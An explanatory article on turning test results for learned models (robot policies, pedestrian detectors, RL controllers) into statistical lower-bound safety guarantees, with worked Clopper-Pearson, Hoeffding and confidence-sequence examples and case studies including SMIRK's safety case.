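# Safety guarantees for learned models as statistical lower bounds

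## What a test score says and what a guarantee says

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Pedestrian detectors in cars, many robot controllers and chatbots are learned models. Developers usually measure such a model by running it on a set of test cases and counting its successes. The result, such as "95% accurate", estimates how well the model performs. A statistical safety guarantee is the stronger claim that the model's true success rate is at least some value, at a stated level of confidence and under stated conditions.

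Engineers would rather have a proof that the model never fails, but Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, explain why they seldom get one. Verification tools that compute approximate bounds on a neural network's behaviour can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions or billions, and an environment such as city traffic is too open to specify in full. Repairing faults one at a time doesn't work either. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that when a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no line of code to correct, and more such mistakes will always turn up. A model that errs once in 10,000 cases may still be good enough for its purpose. So engineers instead measure how often the model fails, and they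 can guarantee only what that measurement supports.

### Estimate and bound

The model's true performance, p, is the probability that it succeeds on a case drawn from the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody ever observes p. Safety engineers tend to work with the failure probability, q = 1 − p. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines a "probability of failure on demand", and Bensalem and colleagues note that a classifier's error rate is the same quantity if it weights each possible input by how often that input occurs in use.

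A tester who runs n cases and sees x successes can report x/n as a point estimate, a single best guess at p. Clopper and Pearson (1934) open *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* by remarking that such a value is of little use without a measure of its reliability. This matters for safety because even a good estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. When Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) took many small samples of simulated robots' performance in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, the raw estimates were too optimistic about half the time, as expected of unbiased estimates.

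A lower confidence bound L is a number that the tester computes from the same data, by a procedure with this property:

P(L ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α for every p.

The quantity 1 − α is the confidence level, usually 95%, which makes α = 0.05. The procedure has to work for every p, however good or bad the model is, because the tester doesn't know p.

The condition is easy to meet on its own, because a tester who ignores the data and always reports L = 0 is never wrong. A useful bound should also tend to lie close to p, a property Vincent and colleagues call tightness. Increasing either confidence or tightness requires more tests.

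### What the 95% refers to

The true performance p is fixed, but L varies with the random draw of test data. A second tester who draws another 100 cases will get a different L for the same model. The 95% is the share of such repetitions in which L is at or below p.

If a tester gets L = 0.924, it does not follow that p is above 0.924 with probability 95%. That inference takes a probability that held before anyone saw the data and attaches it to one particular result. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. They illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the procedure reports an interval that contains every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The interval contains the true average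 in exactly 50% of repetitions, but anyone who sees a particular interval knows whether it does, so they would not give it a 50% chance of being right.

The misreading is common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% marked all six as false. Experience made almost no difference. A later team criticised the questionnaire's design, though over 90% of 1,479 Chinese scientists also endorsed at least one false statement.

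The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound, so it may no longer hold if the procedure is compromised. For example, a company might test twenty candidate models and publish only the highest of the twenty bounds. Each bound alone is too high in at most 5% of repetitions, but the chance that at least one of twenty independent bounds is too high can reach 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Readers can't tell from the published figure that it was selected this way.

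Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, observes that a confidence statement about p also contains two probabilities. In "p is at least 0.999, with 95% confidence", the 0.999 is about future operation and the 95% is about the data already collected. A tester can raise the confidence by accepting a smaller lower bound or by collecting more data, but the choice of confidence level does not change p. As of 2007, Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two risks when failures are very rare.

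Anyone who wants a direct probability for p needs a credible bound instead, which requires a further assumption called a prior distribution. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this requirement for intervals.

### The exact bound for pass-or-fail tests

Suppose that every test ends in success or failure, that no test influences another, and that the model has the same chance p of success each time. The number of successes X then follows the binomial distribution:

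P_p(X = i) = C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n.

To find Clopper and Pearson's bound, a tester checks each possible value of p, the model's true performance, against the data. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 cases right. If p were 0.90, it would score 97 or better in only 0.8% of repeated tests. At 0.92 it would do so in 3.7% of them, and at 0.93 in 7.4%. The tester rejects every value of p that gives so good a result a probability of 5% or less, which rules out 0.90 and 0.92 but not 0.93. The cutoff is 0.924, which is L.

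In general L is the value that solves

P_L(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) · L^i · (1 − L)^(n − i) = α, with i running from x to n,

and L = 0 when there are no successes. Scholz gives a shortcut: L is the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, which Excel computes with the formula BETAINV(α, x, n − x + 1).

The chance of x or more successes rises with p, so L can exceed the true p only when x is so large that P_p(X ≥ x) is below α. These counts run from some number k up to n, so the chance of getting one of them is P_p(X ≥ k), which is also below α. L therefore meets the condition, since it is too high in at most a fraction α of repetitions, whatever p is. Statisticians call the bound exact because this argument uses no approximation.

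Because successes come in whole numbers, an exact method's real error rate is usually somewhat below α, and its bound is somewhat lower than it needs to be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this trade-off and adds that some regulators still insist on exact intervals.

The usual textbook alternative is the normal approximation, which comes from the central limit theorem (CLT) and subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the score. For 97 of 100 it gives 0.942, higher than the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.924. For a perfect score it gives 1.0, so three successes in three tests would be enough to guarantee that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, reports that two-sided 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. *How to Run Statistics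 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods for small AI evaluations, rates two other approximations, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, best on simulated pass-or-fail data. Their coverage is around 95%, higher for some values of p and lower for others. That is fine for ranking chatbots, but a guarantee has to hold for every p, and Scholz, who has accidents and defects in mind, prefers the Clopper-Pearson bound and treats its slack as a bonus.

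### Tests without a failure

When every test succeeds, x = n and the long sum shrinks to a single term, L^n = α. Hence

L = α^(1/n).

A model with success probability L passes n independent tests in a row with probability L^n. The lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of L that makes this probability 0.05. With no failures, 58 tests give L = 0.9497 and 59 give L = 0.9505, so a claim of 95% success takes at least 59 tests. A claim of 99% takes 299 failure-free tests, and a claim of 99.9% takes 2,995.

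The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about exp(−3/n), which for large n is about 1 − 3/n. The failure rate therefore satisfies q ≤ 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Scholz suggests using it only when n is at least 100. Each additional nine in the claimed success rate requires ten times as many tests, and claiming a failure rate of at most one in a million requires three million tests without a failure.

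The model also has to pass every test. Scholz advises anyone trying to show a rate of one in a thousand to conduct 3,000 trials and "hope for the best". A model with a true success rate of 98%, above the required 95%, passes all 59 tests only about 30% of the time. A plan that allows one failure is easier to pass but needs 93 tests for the same claim.

But the tester has to choose the plan beforehand. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually record 59 successes in a row with almost any model, so such a run supports no guarantee. A model that is right 90% of the time needs about 5,000 tests on average to produce one.

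### Hoeffding's inequality

A simpler bound covers more cases, at the cost of being much looser. Let each of n independent results be a number between 0 and 1 with mean p, and let m be their average. Hoeffding's inequality is

P(m − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²) for every t > 0.

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the lower bound

L = m − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

The formula works for partial scores, such as the fraction of a task that a robot completed, as well as for plain successes and failures. It also needs no software and is easy to use in proofs, so it suits people who derive bounds from the training data itself.

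Hoeffding's bound is loose because its margin is the same whether a model scores 50% or 100%. For 97 of 100 the margin is 0.122, so L = 0.848, where the exact bound gave 0.924. The gap widens near a perfect score, because Hoeffding's margin shrinks as 1/√n while the margin in the rule of three shrinks as 1/n.

| Claim about p at 95% confidence | Exact bound, no failures | Exact bound, one failure | Hoeffding, no failures |
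|---|---|---|---|
| at least 95% | 59 tests | 93 tests | 600 tests |
| at least 99% | 299 tests | 473 tests | 14,979 tests |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 tests | 4,742 tests | 1,497,867 tests |

An engineer who has independent pass-or-fail data and reaches for Hoeffding's inequality out of habit is throwing most of the tests away.

### A lower score with a stronger guarantee

If Model A gets 97 of 100 test cases right and Model B gets 1,900 of 2,000, a leaderboard ranks A higher, 97% to 95%.

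The exact lower bounds at 95% confidence are 0.924 for Model A and 0.941 for Model B. The evidence therefore supports "at least 94%" for B but not for A, so if a regulator requires 94%, B qualifies and A needs more testing. The normal approximation would have hidden this difference because it gives a lower bound of 0.942 for both models.

A may well be the better model, and its higher score makes that the best single guess, but it has been tested on too few cases to support a bound as high as B's. If its developers tested it on 2,000 cases and it still scored 97%, its bound would rise to about 0.963, and it would have both a higher score and a higher bound than B.

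### Two ways to be wrong in an acceptance test

Suppose a buyer requires true performance of at least 95% and can run 100 tests. The buyer could accept any model with at least 95 successes, or accept a model only when the lower bound L is at least 0.95. L is 0.938 for 98 successes and 0.953 for 99, so the second rule allows at most one failure.

A buyer should reject a model whose true rate is 93%, but would accept it 29% of the time under the score rule and 0.6% of the time under the bound rule. The buyer would be glad to have a model whose true rate is 98%, and would accept it more than 98% of the time under the score rule. Under the bound rule, the buyer would reject that model about 60% of the time, because two or more failures in 100 tests are quite likely even at 98%.

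An acceptance test can thus go wrong by accepting a model that is too weak or rejecting one that is good enough. The bound rule keeps the chance of wrongful acceptance below α for every model under the requirement, and the chance is 3.7% for a model exactly at 95%. The burden falls entirely on developers whose good models are rejected. Most people would want the risk divided this way for a brake controller, but it would be strange for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

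The remedy for wrongful rejection is more tests. Wiesbrock gives a standard approximation for how many. Let q₀ be the largest failure rate that the buyer allows and q₁ the rate that the developer expects the model to have. Then

n ≥ (z₁ · √(q₁(1 − q₁)) + z₀ · √(q₀(1 − q₀)))² / (q₀ − q₁)²,

where z₁ and z₀ come from the normal distribution and depend on the tolerated chances of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance. With q₀ = 5%, q₁ = 2%, a 10% chance of rejecting the good model and a 5% chance of accepting one at the limit, the formula asks for about 320 tests. A reader who goes to the literature should watch the labels. Wiesbrock calls wrongful rejection the type 1 error and wrongful acceptance the type 2 error, and authors who start from the assumption that the model is inadequate use the two names the other way round.

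The burden of proof also matters, because a safety guarantee is a claim of compliance and requires more than the absence of a proven violation. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example. A manufacturer may have at most 10% defective units, and 13% of a sample of 200 are defective. The lower bound on the defect rate is 9.6%, so the sample does not refute the requirement. But the matching upper bound, by the same formula, is about 17%, so the sample does not show compliance either.

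### What a complete guarantee contains

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. Wiesbrock gives a small example of how much the measured accuracy depends on this. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. One tester measures 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs. Another measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, but each measured the success rate for a population different from the customer's.

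A system's operational distribution is the relative frequency of the situations it meets in use. Safety engineers call this the operational profile. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system may operate, such as particular roads, weather, hours and speeds. It determines which situations the system has to handle, but not how often each occurs. For example, if a driverless taxi's design domain includes rain, increasing the share of its driving done in rain from 2% to 30% can change p a good deal without changing the design domain.

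A complete guarantee then has six parts.

- The quantity bounded. Success per image, per journey and per hour are different things, and an average can hide a great deal. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. With equal numbers of both it meets the requirement on average, while one group runs 200 times the risk of the other.
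- The threshold, meaning the value that p is supposed to reach or that q is supposed to stay under. Many papers write the whole guarantee as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, as Bensalem and colleagues do. Their ε is the limit on q and their δ is α.
- The confidence level, preferably with the number of tests and failures behind it, so that others can recompute the bound.
- The operational distribution to which the bound applies. Vincent and colleagues are explicit that their bounds are valid for the environment from which the samples came. A shift in the distribution after the test leaves the calculation correct and the claim without support.
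- The sampling assumption. The exact bound requires i.i.d. sampling, that is, test cases drawn independently of one another and all from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues name two practices that break it: running trials until enough of them have gone well, and testing while conditions change, for instance as the sun sets. Repetition breaks it too. If a tester runs ten scenes ten times each and the model behaves identically every time, the 100 successes are worth ten, and the bound is 0.741 instead of 0.970.
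- The frozen model version. The tests are evidence about one fixed program. A retrained or updated model is another program with its own p, even if the developers changed it only to repair the failures that the test uncovered.

In an invented example, a complete guarantee might state with 95% confidence that version 4.2 of a detector finds the pedestrian in at least 99% of the daylight images showing one within 30 metres that a bus fleet recorded on its regular routes in one year. The evidence is 299 images, drawn independently and at random from all such images, without a miss. If any of these parts were missing, a reader could not tell what the 99% refers to.

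Even in full, such a statement is usually one piece of a longer argument. Engineers who want permission to operate a dangerous system write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They call it a safety case when it covers only safety. The case makes a broad claim, for example that a driverless bus is acceptably safe on a certain route, and supports it with narrower claims that each need their own evidence. The bound on the detector would support one of these, that the detector rarely misses a pedestrian in an image. The engineers still have to argue that 99% per image is enough, given how many images the bus takes of each person and how fast it can brake; that last year's recordings resemble next year's streets; and that the bus will stop running when conditions fall outside its operational design domain.

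## A robot arm tested fifty times: a lower bound from few trials

Testing a robot is slow because someone has to reset everything after each attempt. Papers on robot learning commonly report a success rate from fewer than 50 trials. In 2024 Vincent and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, worked out how strong a guarantee such a small test can support. They used bounds that statisticians had known for decades, and a few earlier papers had already bounded the average performance of learned robot controllers. Their focus on tightness was new in robotics. They provided the tightest valid bound for pass-or-fail trials, a way to compute how tight it is, and free software. Several later methods for testing robots build on their work, some by the same researchers.

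### Pouring ice in two new settings

In robotics, a policy is the program that decides how the robot moves from what its cameras and other sensors show. The ice-pouring robot ran a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. The policy had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, on an otherwise empty table. Vincent and colleagues then added other objects to the table in two settings. They expected trouble in the setting with a second red object and little harm in the one where nothing else was red.

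The robot arm attempted the task 50 times in each setting. It succeeded 38 times without the second red object and 4 times with it. With the second object present, the robot often failed to grasp the cup. The lower bounds on its success rate at 95% confidence were 0.641 without the object and 0.035 with it.

An operator who needs a 60% success rate can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy is good enough for the first setting. The operator can't make that claim for the second setting, where the lower bound is 0.035. A lower bound can only support claims that p is high, so the evidence that the policy falls short there is the upper bound, which is about 0.17 for the same 50 trials. The sensible next step is to retrain the policy with red objects on the table and test the new version from scratch.

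Each of these statements is wrong in up to 5% of repetitions, so an operator who relies on two of them should allow for up to 10%. Vincent and colleagues account for this when they compare two published policies, RT-2 and VC-1. They compute a lower bound for RT-2 and an upper bound for VC-1, each at 97.5% confidence, and call RT-2 better if its lower bound is above VC-1's upper bound, which it was in all three settings they examined. Unlike a standard test of whether two success rates differ, this method also bounds each policy's success rate.

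### The randomised bound

As the previous section noted, the exact bound of Clopper and Pearson is a little too cautious. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 60%. In 50 trials, it has a 2.8% chance of succeeding at least 37 times and a 5.4% chance of succeeding at least 36 times. If the bound went above 60% at 36 successes, it would be wrong 5.4% of the time, which is more than the permitted 5%. It therefore goes above 60% only at 37 or more successes, and is wrong 2.8% of the time when it could be wrong 5% of the time.

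The randomised bound uses them up. The tester draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and finds the L that solves

P_L(X > x) + (1 − U) · P_L(X = x) = α,

where x is the observed number of successes. Setting U = 0 gives the Clopper-Pearson bound for x successes, and as U approaches 1 the result approaches the Clopper-Pearson bound for x + 1. With 36 successes, L is above 0.60 for about 85% of the possible values of U. That adds 0.85 × 2.6% to the 2.8%, which brings the error rate to exactly 5%.

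With 38 successes in the ice-pouring test, the bound could have been anywhere from 0.640 to 0.662. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, correctly notes that the published 0.641 depends on the random draw of U and that the bound does not allow a tester to stop early. The operator's 60% claim is safe here because even the lowest possible value exceeds 0.60. With 36 successes, however, two honest testers could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and a dishonest one could redraw U until the result was favourable. The plain Clopper-Pearson bound seems the better choice for a safety certificate. It is at most about 0.02 lower in this example, and the operator would not have to explain to a regulator why the result depended on a random number.

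### Expected shortage

Vincent and colleagues measure tightness by the shortage, which is p − L when the bound lies below the true success rate and zero otherwise. Its average over repeated tests is the expected shortage,

ES(p) = ∫ P_p(L ≤ s) ds, with s running from 0 to p.

The randomised bound has the smallest expected shortage of any valid bound, whatever p is. Since the tester doesn't know p, the useful figure is the maximum of ES(p) over all p. For 50 trials at 95% confidence, this maximum is 0.118, so on average the bound falls short of the policy's true success rate by at most that much.

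Fixing any two of confidence, maximum expected shortage and number of trials determines the third. This is most useful before the test, when a team is deciding how many trials to run. A team that can tolerate a maximum expected shortage of 0.118 at 95% confidence needs about 50 trials.

The maximum of ES(p) is hard to compute because the curve can have several peaks, and an ordinary search may stop at the wrong one. Vincent and colleagues rewrite the integral as a function of two arguments, its upper limit and the success rate inside it. The function increases with the first and decreases with the second, so a computer can calculate an upper bound on ES(p) over any interval and discard the intervals that can't contain the maximum.

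### A bound on the whole distribution of reward

Many robot tasks have a graded score, or reward. Suppose one robot scores 0.8 on every run, while another scores 1.0 on four runs out of five and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8, so the average doesn't show that the second robot sometimes scores 0, which most people would want to know.

Vincent and colleagues therefore bound the entire distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a run scores x or less, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of n test runs that did so. Their bound is

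P(F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + ε for every x) ≥ 1 − α.

The margin ε depends only on n and α, and is 0.189 for 40 runs at 95% confidence. A simpler formula, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, gives 0.194, the same margin as Hoeffding's inequality. If each of the two robots had 40 test runs in the proportions above, the tester could say that at most 18.9% of the first robot's runs will score 0.5 or less, and at most 38.9% of the second's.

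The statement holds for all values of x at once, so the tester may look at the data before choosing the pass mark. This freedom makes the bound looser. A tester who had fixed the pass mark at 0.5 in advance and saw 40 passes in 40 runs could put an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. The distribution bound can never go below ε, so with 40 runs it can't show that any bad outcome, including a disaster, is rarer than 18.9%. It is still useful for spotting a policy that is mediocre too often.

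### A check against known answers

Nobody knows the ice-pouring robot's true success rate, so the bounds can only be checked in simulation, where many trials are easy to run. Vincent and colleagues tested diffusion policies on five simulated tasks, including lifting a cube and hanging up a tool, after changing some colours in each scene. For each task, they ran 1,000 trials to estimate true performance and another 4,000 to produce 100 separate bounds from 40 trials each.

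The pass-or-fail bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the task, and in 94.8% overall. The distribution bounds held in 91% to 97%, and in 95.0% overall. The unadjusted estimates were too optimistic about half the time. The 90% came from a task called Square. A procedure with true coverage of 95% would produce a result that low in roughly 3% of such checks, so one among ten is not surprising. Expected shortage was also close to its predicted value, for instance 0.079 against 0.078 for the task of moving a can.

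The effects of the colour changes would have been hard to guess, which is a good argument for testing policies in the new setting instead of reasoning about how they will perform there. A lime-green can on a beige floor greatly reduced one policy's performance, while a blue cube made little difference to another's.

### Stopping when the results look good

All these bounds require the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a robot succeeds exactly half the time, and its maker wants to claim that it does better. The maker recomputes the exact 95% bound after every trial and stops as soon as the bound exceeds 50%. Within 30 trials, this produces the false claim about 13% of the time, although any single bound is wrong at most 5% of the time. With no limit on the number of trials, the maker is certain to reach the false claim eventually.

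Yet stopping early is a reasonable thing to want when each trial takes several minutes of someone's time. Vincent and colleagues recommend confidence sequences for this purpose. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a lower confidence sequence as a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on with the property

P(Lₜ ≤ p for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

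All the lower bounds in the series hold simultaneously in at least 95% of repetitions of the test, so the tester may stop after any trial, for any reason, or continue past the planned end.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out a general way to build such a sequence by betting. Suppose a sceptic believes that the robot succeeds at most 60% of the time. The tester starts with one unit of play money and bets on success in each trial, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 60%. For example, each success might multiply the money by 1.267 and each failure by 0.6, which averages out to 1 at that rate. If the sceptic is right, the tester cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reaches 20 can therefore stop and reject the sceptic's view at 95% confidence. The tester plays the same game against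 every possible success rate, and each term of the sequence, Lₜ, is the lowest rate not yet rejected.

A bound that lets the tester stop early is somewhat looser than one for a fixed number of trials. With 38 successes in 50 trials, the bet just described ends at 17.3 units, so it does not establish the 60% that the fixed-size bound did. Even reaching that total takes those multipliers, which are the best possible ones for 38 successes, and the tester could not have known the result beforehand. Howard and colleagues report that their intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample ones.

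Most robotics researchers want to know which of two policies is better, and stopping a test early can save them many trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each by the usual calculation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that checks the results after every pair of trials and stops when it finds a winner or reaches a maximum set beforehand. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to partial credit by applying the betting method to the difference between two policies' scores. A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, so counting partial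 progress can separate two policies much sooner. The paper reports needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

The latest version ranks many policies at once. Ten policies make 45 pairs to compare, and dividing the 5% error allowance equally among them leaves about 0.1% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns the allowance of each settled pair to the pairs still undecided, and needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods.

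Early stopping does not correct for trials that influence one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, the robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, so each job starts with the workspace as the last one left it. Ten jobs in one run are therefore not ten independent tests, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* advises treating the whole run as one trial or modelling the dependence between jobs.

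### SureSim: a few real trials and many simulated ones

Simulated trials cost almost nothing, but simulators model friction, lighting and much else slightly wrong, so a bound computed from simulated trials alone applies only to performance in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, a method that uses a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct for it.

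The tester draws n + N situations at random from the conditions of interest, simulates all of them, and picks n at random to run on the real robot as well. Let Yᵢ be the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one. The estimate of real performance is

(average of fᵢ over all n + N situations) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n real ones).

The second term is the correction, which the paper calls the rectifier. If the simulator's results are 0.06 too low on average, the correction adds about 0.06. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is, and a betting method like the one above turns it into a confidence interval that is valid for small samples.

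In the first experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The policy had been trained only with a tomato. Badithela and colleagues tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made 3D models of them from photographs. They used 60 objects tested both on the real arm and in simulation, plus up to 700 more tested only in simulation. For the paired objects, scores averaged 0.246 on the real arm and 0.188 in simulation. By combining real and simulated trials, SureSim produced a 90% confidence interval 0.160 wide, 14.4% narrower than the 0.187 from the real trials alone. It saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation.

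The other experiments used π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, with up to about 2,100 additional simulated objects.

| Experiment | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

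SureSim helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. In the last experiment, the real robot succeeded almost every time, so its scores varied little and the simulator didn't help. Even a million simulated trials would not remove the uncertainty in the correction, because the correction comes from the n real trials.

The guarantee also requires the extra simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In these experiments they came from a public library of 3D objects, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. With four starting positions, the π₀ policy scored 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the extra ones. This difference lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.825. Here the mismatch makes the estimate more conservative,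 but a library of easier objects would have made it too high.

### CORE-RL: accepting a policy from a supplier

A company that buys a control policy often can't look inside it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for such policies when they are trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results). The buyer runs the policy for many simulated episodes and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure probability q. The policy passes if the bound is at most 5%.

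An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a budget for safety violations. Both criteria are needed because a policy can meet one while failing the other. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed at its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. Conversely, a policy could avoid safety violations by ending every episode immediately, but it would never reach its goal.

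GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each condition. In a driving task, the best policy failed in 4.60% of episodes, which was below the limit, but they rejected it because its upper bound of 5.10% was above the limit. The bound was that high partly because they wanted 90% confidence across all nine combinations of sensor and actuator noise together, which required higher confidence for each one. For a single condition at 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

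The noise tests also show how quickly a guarantee can stop holding as noise increases. Without noise, a policy for another navigation task failed in 2.9% of episodes, which was low enough to pass. With sensor noise at the 0.05 level, on a scale set by each sensor's range, it failed in 38.9%. The lower bounds on average reward, which rely on Hoeffding's inequality, are much less informative. For the same policy without noise, the average reward was 21.7, but the bound was −278.

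The closer a policy's failure rate is to the limit, the more episodes it takes to show that it is under the limit. These are the smallest tests that support "q is at most 5%" at 90% confidence:

| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The bound's margin must be no larger than the gap between the observed rate and 5%. Because the margin shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, a gap half as wide requires about four times as many episodes.

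GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with a few episodes and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. With a Clopper-Pearson bound, this runs into the optional stopping problem again. Suppose a buyer runs 45 episodes and accepts the policy if there are no failures. Otherwise the buyer continues to 77 episodes and accepts with one failure, then to 105 with two, and then to 132 with three. A policy with a failure rate just over 5% would be accepted about 20% of the time, twice the stated 10%. This does not affect the published results, which used a fixed 10,000 episodes, but a buyer who follows the suggestion should use a confidence sequence.

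## A pedestrian detector in a safety case: where the score enters the argument

The robot tests scored a complete task, such as pouring ice or reaching a goal. In a car, the learned model is usually one component among several, and its score matters only through an argument linking it to the safety of the vehicle. Few such arguments are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, released a complete one, along with the code and images, for SMIRK, a system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They also made its operational design domain as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

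The SMIRK safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. Even for SMIRK's empty country road, the method required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

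### From a hazard to a percentage

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the contents of the box. Because the autoencoder learned only from the training images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. SMIRK treats an object with a large reconstruction error as an anomaly and does not brake for it. If the error is small and the object passes a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full force.

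In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing about it. The top-level requirement therefore says that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They derived two further requirements, one from the "if", to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and one from the "only if", to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data.

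Neither of these sets a permitted error rate. The rates come one level down, in requirements on the detector's performance:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image.

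The 93% comes from an example Hawkins and colleagues give of how to word a requirement, not from an estimate of how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable. Borg and colleagues adopted the figure and report that they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests.

A proper derivation would start from harm, as *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows for stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs a car meets in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign as the car approaches, so the engineers then work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right for the car to stop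 in time. The paper's final requirement is that the detector get 95% of frames right within 80 m. The paper gives no figures for the steps in between, so readers can't check the 95%, but those who dispute it know which quantities to ask about.

### Scores set against limits

The images show eight simulated figures, each walking or running along the same 616 routes in front of a stationary car. Borg and colleagues used three figures for development and two for the developers' own tests. They kept the last three for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from another company ran this verification on 208,884 images, 202,712 of which show a pedestrian. A detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

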